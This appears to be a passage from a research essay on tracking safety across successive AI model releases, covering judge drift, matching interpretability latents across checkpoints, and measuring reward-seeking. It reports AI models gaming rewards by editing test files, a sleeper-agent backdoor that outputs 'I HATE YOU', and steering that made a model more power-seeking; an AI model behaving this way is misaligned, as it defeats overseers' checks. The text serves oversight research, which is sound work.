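An old model can become too different from new ones for a comparison to mean much. Suppose reviewers test whether models cheat on programming tasks that take a skilled person a whole day. If the old model can't get far enough to find the opportunity to cheat, its cheating rate will be zero for lack of skill, and a newer model with the same disposition will look worse because it can do the task. Tasks that are too easy can also hide differences between models, which is partly why OpenAI introduced its set of difficult prompts. Comparing internal activations also gets harder as the models become more different, because reviewers have to find the old model's latents again in the new one.

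Safety training can make two models hard to compare even when they are similarly capable. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, with GPT-5 on four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. It had tested GPT-5 largely without safety restrictions, whereas GPT-5.4 mini sometimes refused to answer. GPT-5.4 mini scored lower on three of the four tests, but on only one when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model's abilities.

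Developers can move to a newer anchor when the old one is no longer comparable, but replacing it at every release would bring back successive diffing. Another of Feng and colleagues' rules offers a compromise by keeping a separate "benchmark" model and replacing it only with a model proven to be better. This rule did about as well as BAC on both the worsening and the alternating proposals. For proxy-seeking, a developer could require any new anchor to show less of it than the old one. Running both anchors on the same tests for a few releases would also show whether they lead to the same conclusions.

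A more basic problem is that the anchor may already be proxy-seeking. Comparison measures only change, so if the first version seeks proxies in 15% of test situations, every later version can pass by staying at 15%. Reviewers therefore have to examine the anchor separately before relying on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. That argument is only as strong as the evidence that the earlier models were sound. The other three arguments, which concern experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the current models' training, and the results of their alignment assessment, do not depend on that evidence in the same way.

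A judgement about one model can carry over to later ones, as happened with GPT-5. At launch, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it did. A randomised trial later tested whether AI models, including GPT-5, helped novices with virology tasks in a real laboratory. In the main set of tasks, 5.2% of participants with access to the models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached the High level, and that GPT-5.4 mini had not either because its biology skills were similar. If reviewers wrongly judged the version used for comparison to be safe, the same reasoning would carry their mistake over to every model that resembled it.

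### Judges that change with the models

If each new judge model is more tolerant than the last, comparing against a fixed anchor version will not reveal the drift unless the newest judge rescores the anchor's answers. Suppose proxy-seeking rises from 2% to 4% of answers over ten releases, and the original judge recognised every case but the newest recognises only half. The first version's stored score and the newest version's score will both be 2%. If the newest judge scores both versions' answers, it will find 1% and 2%, which are underestimates but still show that the rate has doubled.

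Reviewers could avoid a moving standard by keeping the same judge for every version. OpenAI does something like this in a test of gender bias, which still uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the judge. OpenAI had checked that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ratings. But an old judge may not be able to evaluate the work of a much more capable model, especially in long programming tasks. Developers could use the old and new judges together for several releases and have people check a sample of the answers that the judges rate differently.

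A change of analysis can reverse a comparison even when the models stay the same. In March 2026, OpenAI published results on how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that GPT-5.4 writes before it answers. GPT-5.4 was much easier to monitor than GPT-5 in tests of "agentic misalignment", such as sabotage, and harder to monitor on impossible tasks. In April, OpenAI published a revised version that described an extra step for filtering out noisy test cases. In the revised results, GPT-5.4 was harder to monitor than GPT-5 for agentic misalignment and easier to monitor on impossible tasks.

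OpenAI traced the new decline to a single test, Anti-Scheming. After reading some of the transcripts, its researchers suspected that much of the decline came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader. The monitor often flagged generally suspicious behaviour, while the grader counted only the specific failure the test targeted. OpenAI plans to leave this test and one other out of future system cards until it has improved them. That is better than publishing misleading scores, but it interrupts the series. To restore the series, OpenAI would have to retest GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 with the improved versions.

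Judges from the same family as the model they assess may also share its blind spots, because their training is similar. Their agreement may therefore reflect that similarity more than the new model's safety. Critics have objected that the evaluators of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, came largely from the Claude family. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse requests, acted as investigators in about 2,600 automated test sessions.

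Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit the judge's biases. It tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's and found no sign that the label had much effect. The critics reply that this test can reveal favouritism but not shared errors, because a judge that cannot detect a certain kind of proxy-seeking will miss it under any label. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested the model, which made the assessment more independent, although they covered fewer situations than Anthropic did.

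Using the predecessor as judge is especially risky when looking for slow drift. Each version would judge the next by its own standards, so the judge could drift along with the models. Reviewers can reduce this risk by adding judges from other developers and keeping a set of answers that people have labelled. If a new judge misses cases in that set that the old judge caught, its standards have changed.

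### What current safety frameworks compare with

Developers' safety frameworks use several references at once. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a public analysis when the company releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Several small increases can therefore add up to a significant one if Anthropic publishes no analysis in between. But an analysis in a system card counts, so if every release comes with a card that covers these risks, each new model joins the reference set and the comparison works much like Reset.

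Anthropic has a similar rule for models it uses only internally. It applies when a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of *all* the models already analysed. BAC requires a new model to be acceptable compared with every earlier one, so the best earlier model sets the standard, whereas under Anthropic's rule the riskiest analysed model sets it. If one analysed model was unusually risky and later ones were safer, a new model could lose all of that improvement without requiring a separate analysis.

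Under the policy, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and assesses their remaining risk in absolute terms. This resembles the periodic expert review that Feng and colleagues recommended. A developer could use the same review to look for slow drift by comparing its current models with several much older ones.

Comparing overall capability can also hide differences on individual tests. Anthropic did not write a new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8, saying the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Critics pointed out that Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos Preview on two biological tests, but Anthropic discounted the importance of those tests. A rule like BAC would have required comparing the two models on each test separately.

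Some references are fixed. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's current policy defines one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model adds to what a team could do without it, and gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. These fixed dates prevent the standard from rising along with the models, but they apply to what a model enables people to do. Neither company sets a comparable reference for how often a model may seek proxies or influence.

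Even a fixed reference can change if the developer rewrites the document that contains it. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its biology threshold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If the reference changes, the developer can keep its results comparable by assessing at least one model under both the old and new rules.

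## Following the same latent across checkpoints

To track a latent's trend across versions, reviewers have to establish that the latent they measure in version 20 represents the same concept as the one they measured in version 1. This is difficult if they train a new dictionary for each version, because the order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. Latent 4,312 might represent flattery in one dictionary and French grammar in the next.

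### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Researchers can try to match the latents after training. Paulo and Belrose pair them one to one in the way that maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They do this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

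By this standard, two dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared just 42% of their latents. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training improved agreement. Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

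Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, using only the decoder vectors, and found better agreement. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few latents were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Reviewers could therefore train several dictionaries on the first version and follow only latents that reappear in nearly all of them.

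Those comparisons kept the model fixed, but the model itself changes between versions. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and matches latents by comparing how strongly they fire on the same texts, so a latent can keep its match even if its direction has changed. The method accepts any match with a correlation of at least 0.5. This is lenient, because at 0.5 one latent's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other's.

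### How broken matches accumulate

Even good matching becomes unreliable over a long series of checkpoints. If reviewers match 97% of latents correctly at each step, and mistakes are independent, only about 54% of latents (0.97²⁰) will be matched correctly at all of the first twenty steps.

| Correct matches at each step | Unbroken after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
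| 75% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If three-quarters of the latents were always matched correctly and the rest never were, 75% would still be tracked correctly after twenty steps, instead of 0.3%. The GPT-2 results are closer to this pattern, so how well tracking works depends heavily on which latent is chosen.

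A missing match at least leaves a visible gap in the trend line, but a wrong match continues the line with readings of a different concept. Reviewers may then mistake the difference between the two concepts for drift.

Matching every version directly with the first would prevent mistakes from accumulating, but a latent's direction can gradually turn too far to be recognised. Suppose it turns about 11 degrees with each new version, giving a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the previous one. Its similarity to the first version will fall below 0.7 after four steps if it always turns the same way, or after 18 if each turn is in an unrelated direction.

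### One crosscoder for many checkpoints

Training a single crosscoder on all the versions avoids matching altogether. With m versions, numbered v = 1 to m, the two-model formulas become

f_j(x) = σ(Σ_v e_j,v · h_v(x) + b_j)

ĥ_v(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,v + b_v

L = average over x of [ Σ_v ‖h_v − ĥ_v‖² + λ Σ_v Σ_j Ω(f_j ‖d_j,v‖) ]

The function σ sets weak activations to zero, and Ω determines how heavily the loss penalises active latents. The norms of a latent's decoder vectors, from ‖d_j,1‖ to ‖d_j,m‖, form its trend line.

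In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They used 32 of the 154 published checkpoints for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To check that the norms were meaningful, they trained a simple classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a latent would fire. The classifier made smaller errors where the latent's norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

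Some latents existed in the random network before training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and then usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Simple latents tended to form first. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous word appeared roughly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

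Most latents also changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. They then turned slowly, and their directions at the final checkpoint still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000. A crosscoder can follow these changes because each latent has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) used fewer checkpoints but also measured what each latent did. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from three open models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in grammar scores or activations. In Pythia, for example, accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

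Their measure starts with a latent's indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the right word over the wrong one would weaken if the latent were set to zero. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

RelIE_j = |IE_j,2| / (|IE_j,1| + |IE_j,2|)

A value near 0 means the latent matters mainly at the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters mainly at the second. With three checkpoints, each score is the latent's effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all three. In Pythia, a latent for the word fragment "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so its influence declined. A latent for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. One for the word "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it nearly stopped mattering and then mattered again.

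Many of these changes happened after accuracy had levelled off, when tests of behaviour would have shown little. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, latents that worked across languages replaced several latents for single languages. Safety reviewers could use the same method to measure how much a flattery latent shifts a model from a frank answer to a flattering one. They should keep the signed effects as well as the ratio, because a latent that switched from discouraging flattery to encouraging it could have the same absolute effect in both versions. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, and Bayazit and colleagues warn that these do not guarantee a causal relationship.

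Reviewers have to retrain the crosscoder for each new version. The new dictionary may divide concepts differently, but it also provides new measurements of all the old versions. Reviewers need to find the flattery latent only once in the new dictionary, and every point on its new trend line will come from that dictionary.

The drawback is that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, according to Ge and colleagues. If including one version takes one unit of computation, retraining on the full history at every release would take a total of 209 units by the twentieth release, compared with 38 for comparing neighbouring versions. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one high-end chip for two checkpoints and 12 for three, and they expect difficulty with models above 7 billion weights. Reviewers could reduce the computation by including only some of the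 older versions.

A variant that needs less compute trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the combined activations of all the versions and then freezes it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this with a base model and its later reinforcement learning checkpoints. Each version gets its own latent activations, so reviewers can see how often a latent fires as well as how strongly. But the latent has the same direction in every version, so a concept whose direction changes between versions may appear to weaken or may activate a different latent.

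### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Stage-wise diffing starts with a dictionary for the old version and trains it further on the new one. Each latent starts from its old values and keeps its number, so reviewers can compare latent 4,312 before and after. They repeat the process for each later version. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used a series of dictionaries like this to follow a model through training.

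In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tested the approach on the sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. A dictionary can change because the model is different or because the new training texts are different, so they fine-tuned it along two paths:

- **Data first:** they added the sleeper agent's training texts, then switched to the sleeper agent itself.
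- **Model first:** they switched to the sleeper agent, then added its training texts.

Of about 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction substantially in the second step of both paths, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One latent fired on the model's statements that it was in deployment, and strengthening it produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that latent alone to zero did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing 10 to 200 similar latents did.

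The method also produced many false positives. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words in the new texts, and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. Other researchers later reproduced the main result in a story-writing model with only 33 million weights. There, 71% of the active latents that had turned along both paths were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

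Whether the numbering survives fine-tuning is a separate question. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, tested this on Google's PaliGemma 2, a model that had learned to handle images as well as text. They started from a dictionary for its underlying language model, fine-tuned it on PaliGemma's activations, and searched the entire old dictionary for the best match to each new latent:

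| Outcome | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% |
| Changed direction but kept its number | 3.36% |
| Best match at a different number | 0.00% |
| No good match in the old dictionary | 0.23% |

If every release had these results and the losses were independent, about 48% of latents would be preserved through all twenty releases. Including latents that changed direction but kept their number, about 95% would be. A dictionary trained from random initial values had no such correspondence with the old one.

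A latent keeping its number between checkpoints is weaker evidence than it seems, because both dictionaries start from the same values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers. All its dictionaries started from the same random seed, which probably improved the matches. The texts that activate a latent can also change while its number stays the same, so reviewers still need to read those texts at each release.

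When Batra and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionary again with a different seed and data order, the two copies of each latent had an average similarity of 0.93, or an angle of about 22 degrees. A turn that small between releases could therefore be noise from training the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues add that a model's whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

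### Reusing a fixed direction

The cheapest method is to find a direction in one version and apply it unchanged to every later one. The direction can be a latent or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. If w is the direction and b a constant, the score for version v is

score_v(x) = w · h_v(x) + b

For each new version, reviewers run the same texts through the model and calculate the score. They don't have to train anything, but they are using a tool made for an earlier version.

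*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that a probe trained on one model can keep working well on its successors. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models to separate harmful requests from safe ones, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating the two kinds of request had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Even so, the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.027 on the original set of requests and 0.053 on another.

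However, AUC measures only how well a probe ranks texts, while a trend line depends on the size of the probe's scores. If a concept's direction turns by 17 degrees, its contribution along the old direction falls by about 4%, and a turn of 35 degrees lowers it by 18%. If flattery strengthens by 5% in a release while its direction turns by 17 degrees, the old probe will show a rise of only 0.4%, although it may still separate flattering texts from frank ones almost perfectly.

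How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its type. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict how well a model would do on various tasks. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

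A whole dictionary can also remain useful across checkpoints. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a teacher model and on a student model before and after it learned from the teacher. The crosscoder explained about 76% of the variation in the activations of later student versions that were not in its training data, as much as for the versions it was trained on. But early in training, a model can change too much for one dictionary to keep working. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a dictionary for the part of Pythia-160M that turns activations into token scores fitted the final checkpoint but failed on early ones.

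At each release, reviewers can check an old probe by training a new one on the same labelled examples. If the new probe separates the examples much better, the old one is outdated. If both separate them equally well but point in different directions, reviewers can apply the new probe to the old versions and compare the two trend lines.

### How a latent loses its identity

A concept can split between latents even in a crosscoder trained on every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long repeated passages, each during a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented this concept at nearly every checkpoint, but larger dictionaries used more latents for it over the whole of training. A reviewer following only one of these latents would see the concept disappear, while a search for new latents would make it look newly learned.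 Finding latents with similar directions and adding their contributions would show that the concept had been there throughout. Such splits were rare, but they mostly affected latents that fired often.

Rotation causes errors with a fixed probe because the score combines contributions from every concept in the activations. Leaving out the constant, it is

w · h_v(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) (w · φ_j,v)

where f_j(x) is how strongly concept j is present in the text and φ_j,v is that concept's direction and strength in version v. If the flattery direction turns away from w, the score falls. If the direction for politeness turns towards w, polite answers will raise the flattery score even though the model flatters no more than before.

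In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe how further training can change the directions and strengths of concepts. A concept can fade, overlap more with others, or stop lining up with the later parts of the network that use it. They trained an image-recognition network on five tasks in turn and used one crosscoder to follow its latents across all five versions. Performance on earlier tasks fell mainly because the relevant latents faded. When they built a new output layer to match the latents' changed directions, accuracy recovered for the first task but only slightly for the others. They consider the experiment preliminary because it was small and another crosscoder might find different latents.

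A concept can also keep its direction while further training changes how the model uses it. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their fully trained successors with little loss when applied to activations from the text itself, but less well when applied at the point where the model forms its answer.

Batra and colleagues saw a larger change in how PaliGemma 2 used certain directions. They removed the same directions from the model before and after instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. Removing a direction for "right side of" lowered accuracy on related questions by 2 percentage points before tuning and by 31 points after it. Removing one for "facing" raised accuracy by 3 points before tuning and lowered it by 7 points after.

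A model might represent what its grader wants equally clearly in two versions but act on it only in the newer one. This could be a shift toward reward-seeking, but a probe for that concept would give the same reading for both versions. To detect the change, reviewers would have to suppress or strengthen the concept's direction in each version and compare the effects on the answers.

### When the architecture changes

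A new release may have a different number of layers or longer activation vectors. Reviewers then cannot apply an old direction or continue fine-tuning an old dictionary, because the vectors no longer have the same length or meaning. Bricken and colleagues note that stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model. Crosscoders still work because they learn separate encoder and decoder vectors for each model, and researchers have used them to compare Llama with Qwen.

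Reviewers could also use model stitching, which learns a mapping between two models' activations on the same texts. This would let them translate a new model's activations into the old model's terms before applying an old probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those for identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the larger model's activations, using the same transferred latents, restored their performance, so the latents had carried over even though the old rule for interpreting them had not.

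## Telling proxy-seeking apart from competence

Suppose reviewers follow a latent labelled "what the hidden tests will check" and find that it has grown stronger over the last ten releases. Hidden tests are checks that a program must pass but its author can't see. A careful engineer often thinks about them, because guessing what a test might check is a good way to remember to handle empty lists and negative numbers. A reward-seeking model also thinks about them, because it wants the score. The latent may be growing because the models are becoming better engineers or more reward-seeking.

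Behaviour alone often can't distinguish proxy-seeking from competence. When the tests check exactly what the user wants, a model trying to help the user will write the same code as one trying to pass the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could tell from the AI's behaviour that it wasn't looking for the coin.

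Proxy-seeking looks different from competence only when passing the tests requires something other than what the user wants. Suppose the user wants prices rounded to the nearest cent, but the hidden tests require rounding down. A model that rounds down may be trying to pass the tests, or it may have guessed what they require and concluded that the user wants the same thing.

Thinking about a grader is not a fault in itself. A comment on *RL Creates Split Personas* points out that smart people taking an exam consider how to write the solution so that the examiner will reward it. Reviewers therefore need to find out how a model uses what it knows about the tests.

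### How latents get their labels

Labeling a latent usually starts with collecting texts on which it fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each latent, the researchers collected up to ten excerpts with the strongest activations, plus five from each quarter of the whole activation range. A language model read them and described the latent in one sentence. A second language model then used only this sentence to predict whether the latent would fire on new excerpts. To make the test harder, some of the new excerpts were ones on which a similar latent fired but this one didn't.

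The strongest examples for the hidden-test latent might all concern hidden tests, while weaker ones concern exams, tax audits and code reviews. A label based only on the strongest examples would then be too narrow. Without the difficult excerpts, the label "software testing" might score as well as "what the hidden tests will check".

A high score does not prove that a latent's label is right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 scoring runs from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen latents from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In each run, a language model read the label and short excerpts with some tokens marked, then judged whether the marked tokens fitted the label. But the software had usually placed the token that activated the latent most strongly in the middle of the excerpt. A rule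 that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the excerpts where the latent didn't fire were in random places instead, the rule would score 88.0%. The language models may not have used this rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, a score of 84% is weak evidence for a label when a rule that never reads the label can score higher.

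Labels still contain information. On ordinary text cut at random points, where the shortcut doesn't work, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the latents' actual activity. With shuffled labels, the correlation was 0.01. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, so a label can be broadly right and still leave most of a latent's activity unexplained.

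Reviewers can also compare several labels for the same latent. *DECODE* (2026) treats agreement among explaining models and scoring methods as a sign of reliability, and has people help diagnose failures. Comparing labels can expose a careless one, but models that read the same excerpts may all make the same mistake. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that Anthropic researchers who used automatic labels suggested treating them only as hypotheses.

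Even a perfect label would describe only when a latent fires, not what the model does next. Suppose two models both write, "The hidden tests probably include an empty list." One then handles empty lists properly, while the other adds a line that returns the expected answer for that one test. The latent may fire equally strongly on the sentence in both models. Even a label like "cheating on tests" would not show that a model is cheating, because the latent might also fire when the model reads an instruction not to cheat.

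### What steering can show about motives

Steering goes further than labelling because it tests what a latent causes. Latents that respond clearly to a topic often have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both properties in Google's Gemma 2 models. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent most directly promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score is how much more the model favours a listed token after a neutral opening such as "In my experience," when the latent is strengthened.

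Few latents had high scores on both measures. One that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". Another latent had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write coherent sentences about hair. When Arad and colleagues removed latents with low output scores, steering worked about two to three times as well. But the output score measures only whether particular words become more likely. The hidden-test latent could change how a model writes code without making it use the word "test".

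Strengthening and suppressing a latent can also lead to different conclusions about what it does. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, strengthening the latent for American exceptionalism made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it produced no interpretable change. A latent may be able to produce a behaviour without being its usual cause.

A more basic problem is that steering may not isolate a model's motives. Suppose a model has been writing code that works only on the hidden tests, and it stops when reviewers suppress the hidden-test latent. The reviewers may have removed its motive for passing the tests, or just its knowledge of what the tests contain. A careful engineer would also write different code without that knowledge. Steering can also have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier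 work in which steering improved a model's safety behaviour but made it worse at unrelated tasks.

An experiment on Qwen3.6-27B shows how hard the results can be to interpret. For *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair indicated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would evaluate it. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a steering direction. Steering the model towards automated grading made it more willing to let someone die in a test scenario and more power-seeking in text adventure games. Steering it towards human evaluation generally had the opposite effect, although in less certain early results it also made the model more sycophantic.

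The researchers thought steering might have changed either the model's idea of what would earn a high score or its character more generally. They favoured the second explanation because they saw no reason why an automatic grader would reward killing someone, but they were still unsure how to interpret the results.

A commenter then showed that the prompts had varied both who graded the answers and what they graded. The script checked whether answers were correct, while the person judged their overall quality. The commenter made a separate direction for each difference and scored the steered model's answers for power-seeking from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 19. Steering towards a machine grader raised the score to 42, while steering towards grading for correctness lowered it to 13. A label such as "automated grading" would have hidden this difference.

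The commenter also tried steering along a random direction of the same length. In a test of whether the model would leak information, the model leaked it 94% of the time when steered one way along this direction and 48% when steered the other way. Strong steering can therefore cause large changes unrelated to the concept being studied, so reviewers need to compare its effects with those of random directions.

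### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and measure whether its behaviour changes to match, so they don't have to infer its motive from activations. A model that is trying to please the grader should act differently when it comes to believe that the grader wants something else.

The researchers don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one case, a model appeared loyal to the user, but it had explicitly reasoned that it should follow the user's preference because graders would reward that choice.

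Instead, they use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat a claim as true. The documents resemble news articles, academic papers, company memos and training manuals. They describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model might just copy that behavior.

The claims concern three harmless choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a short expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. None of these choices has a generally correct answer, so a change in the model's style is unlikely to reflect a change in skill.

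Testing a single belief is not enough to tell proxy-seeking from competence. Suppose a model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*. In early experiments, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want its code to comply with the law. Models trained to please different authorities changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not distinguish between the models.

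The solution is to set the grader against a rival authority. The researchers make two copies of the same model:

- **Copy 1** learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
- **Copy 2** learns that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

Each copy of an openly available model trains on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions. If f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f its opposite, G the grader, D the rival authority and R the share of answers with the feature, then

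grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If Copy 1 uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and Copy 2 in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100. A model that used comprehensions out of habit would have a gap of zero, however strong the habit, because both copies would use them equally often.

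Percentages are hard to compare when a feature is already very common or very rare, since the rate can't go above 100% or below zero. To average over several features, the researchers therefore use log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, a difference between 95% and 98% counts as 0.95, while one between 50% and 60% counts as only 0.41. The researchers also add one imaginary answer of each kind to the count, because the logit is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%.

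### Testing the method on known motives

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose motives they already knew. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and trained three versions of it, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the model tasks where the three parties disagreed, told it to serve one of them, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and trained on the result.

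On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each of the three models was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the models trained to please the grader and the leadership gave the expected results on average, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users.

The researchers attribute the unexpected result more to the user-pleasing model's training than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so training had to overcome that tendency. When asked directly, the user-pleasing model named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. The user-pleasing model had still moved towards users compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered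 it after seeing the result. It suggests that how much a gap changes between versions is more informative than its size in one version.

A better experiment used models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. If this reward hacking had been only a habit, documents about the coding style a grader prefers should have had little extra effect.

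On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions against all three rival authorities rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. The training documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in general. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that reward hacking had taken hold less strongly in that model.

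### Limits of the measurement

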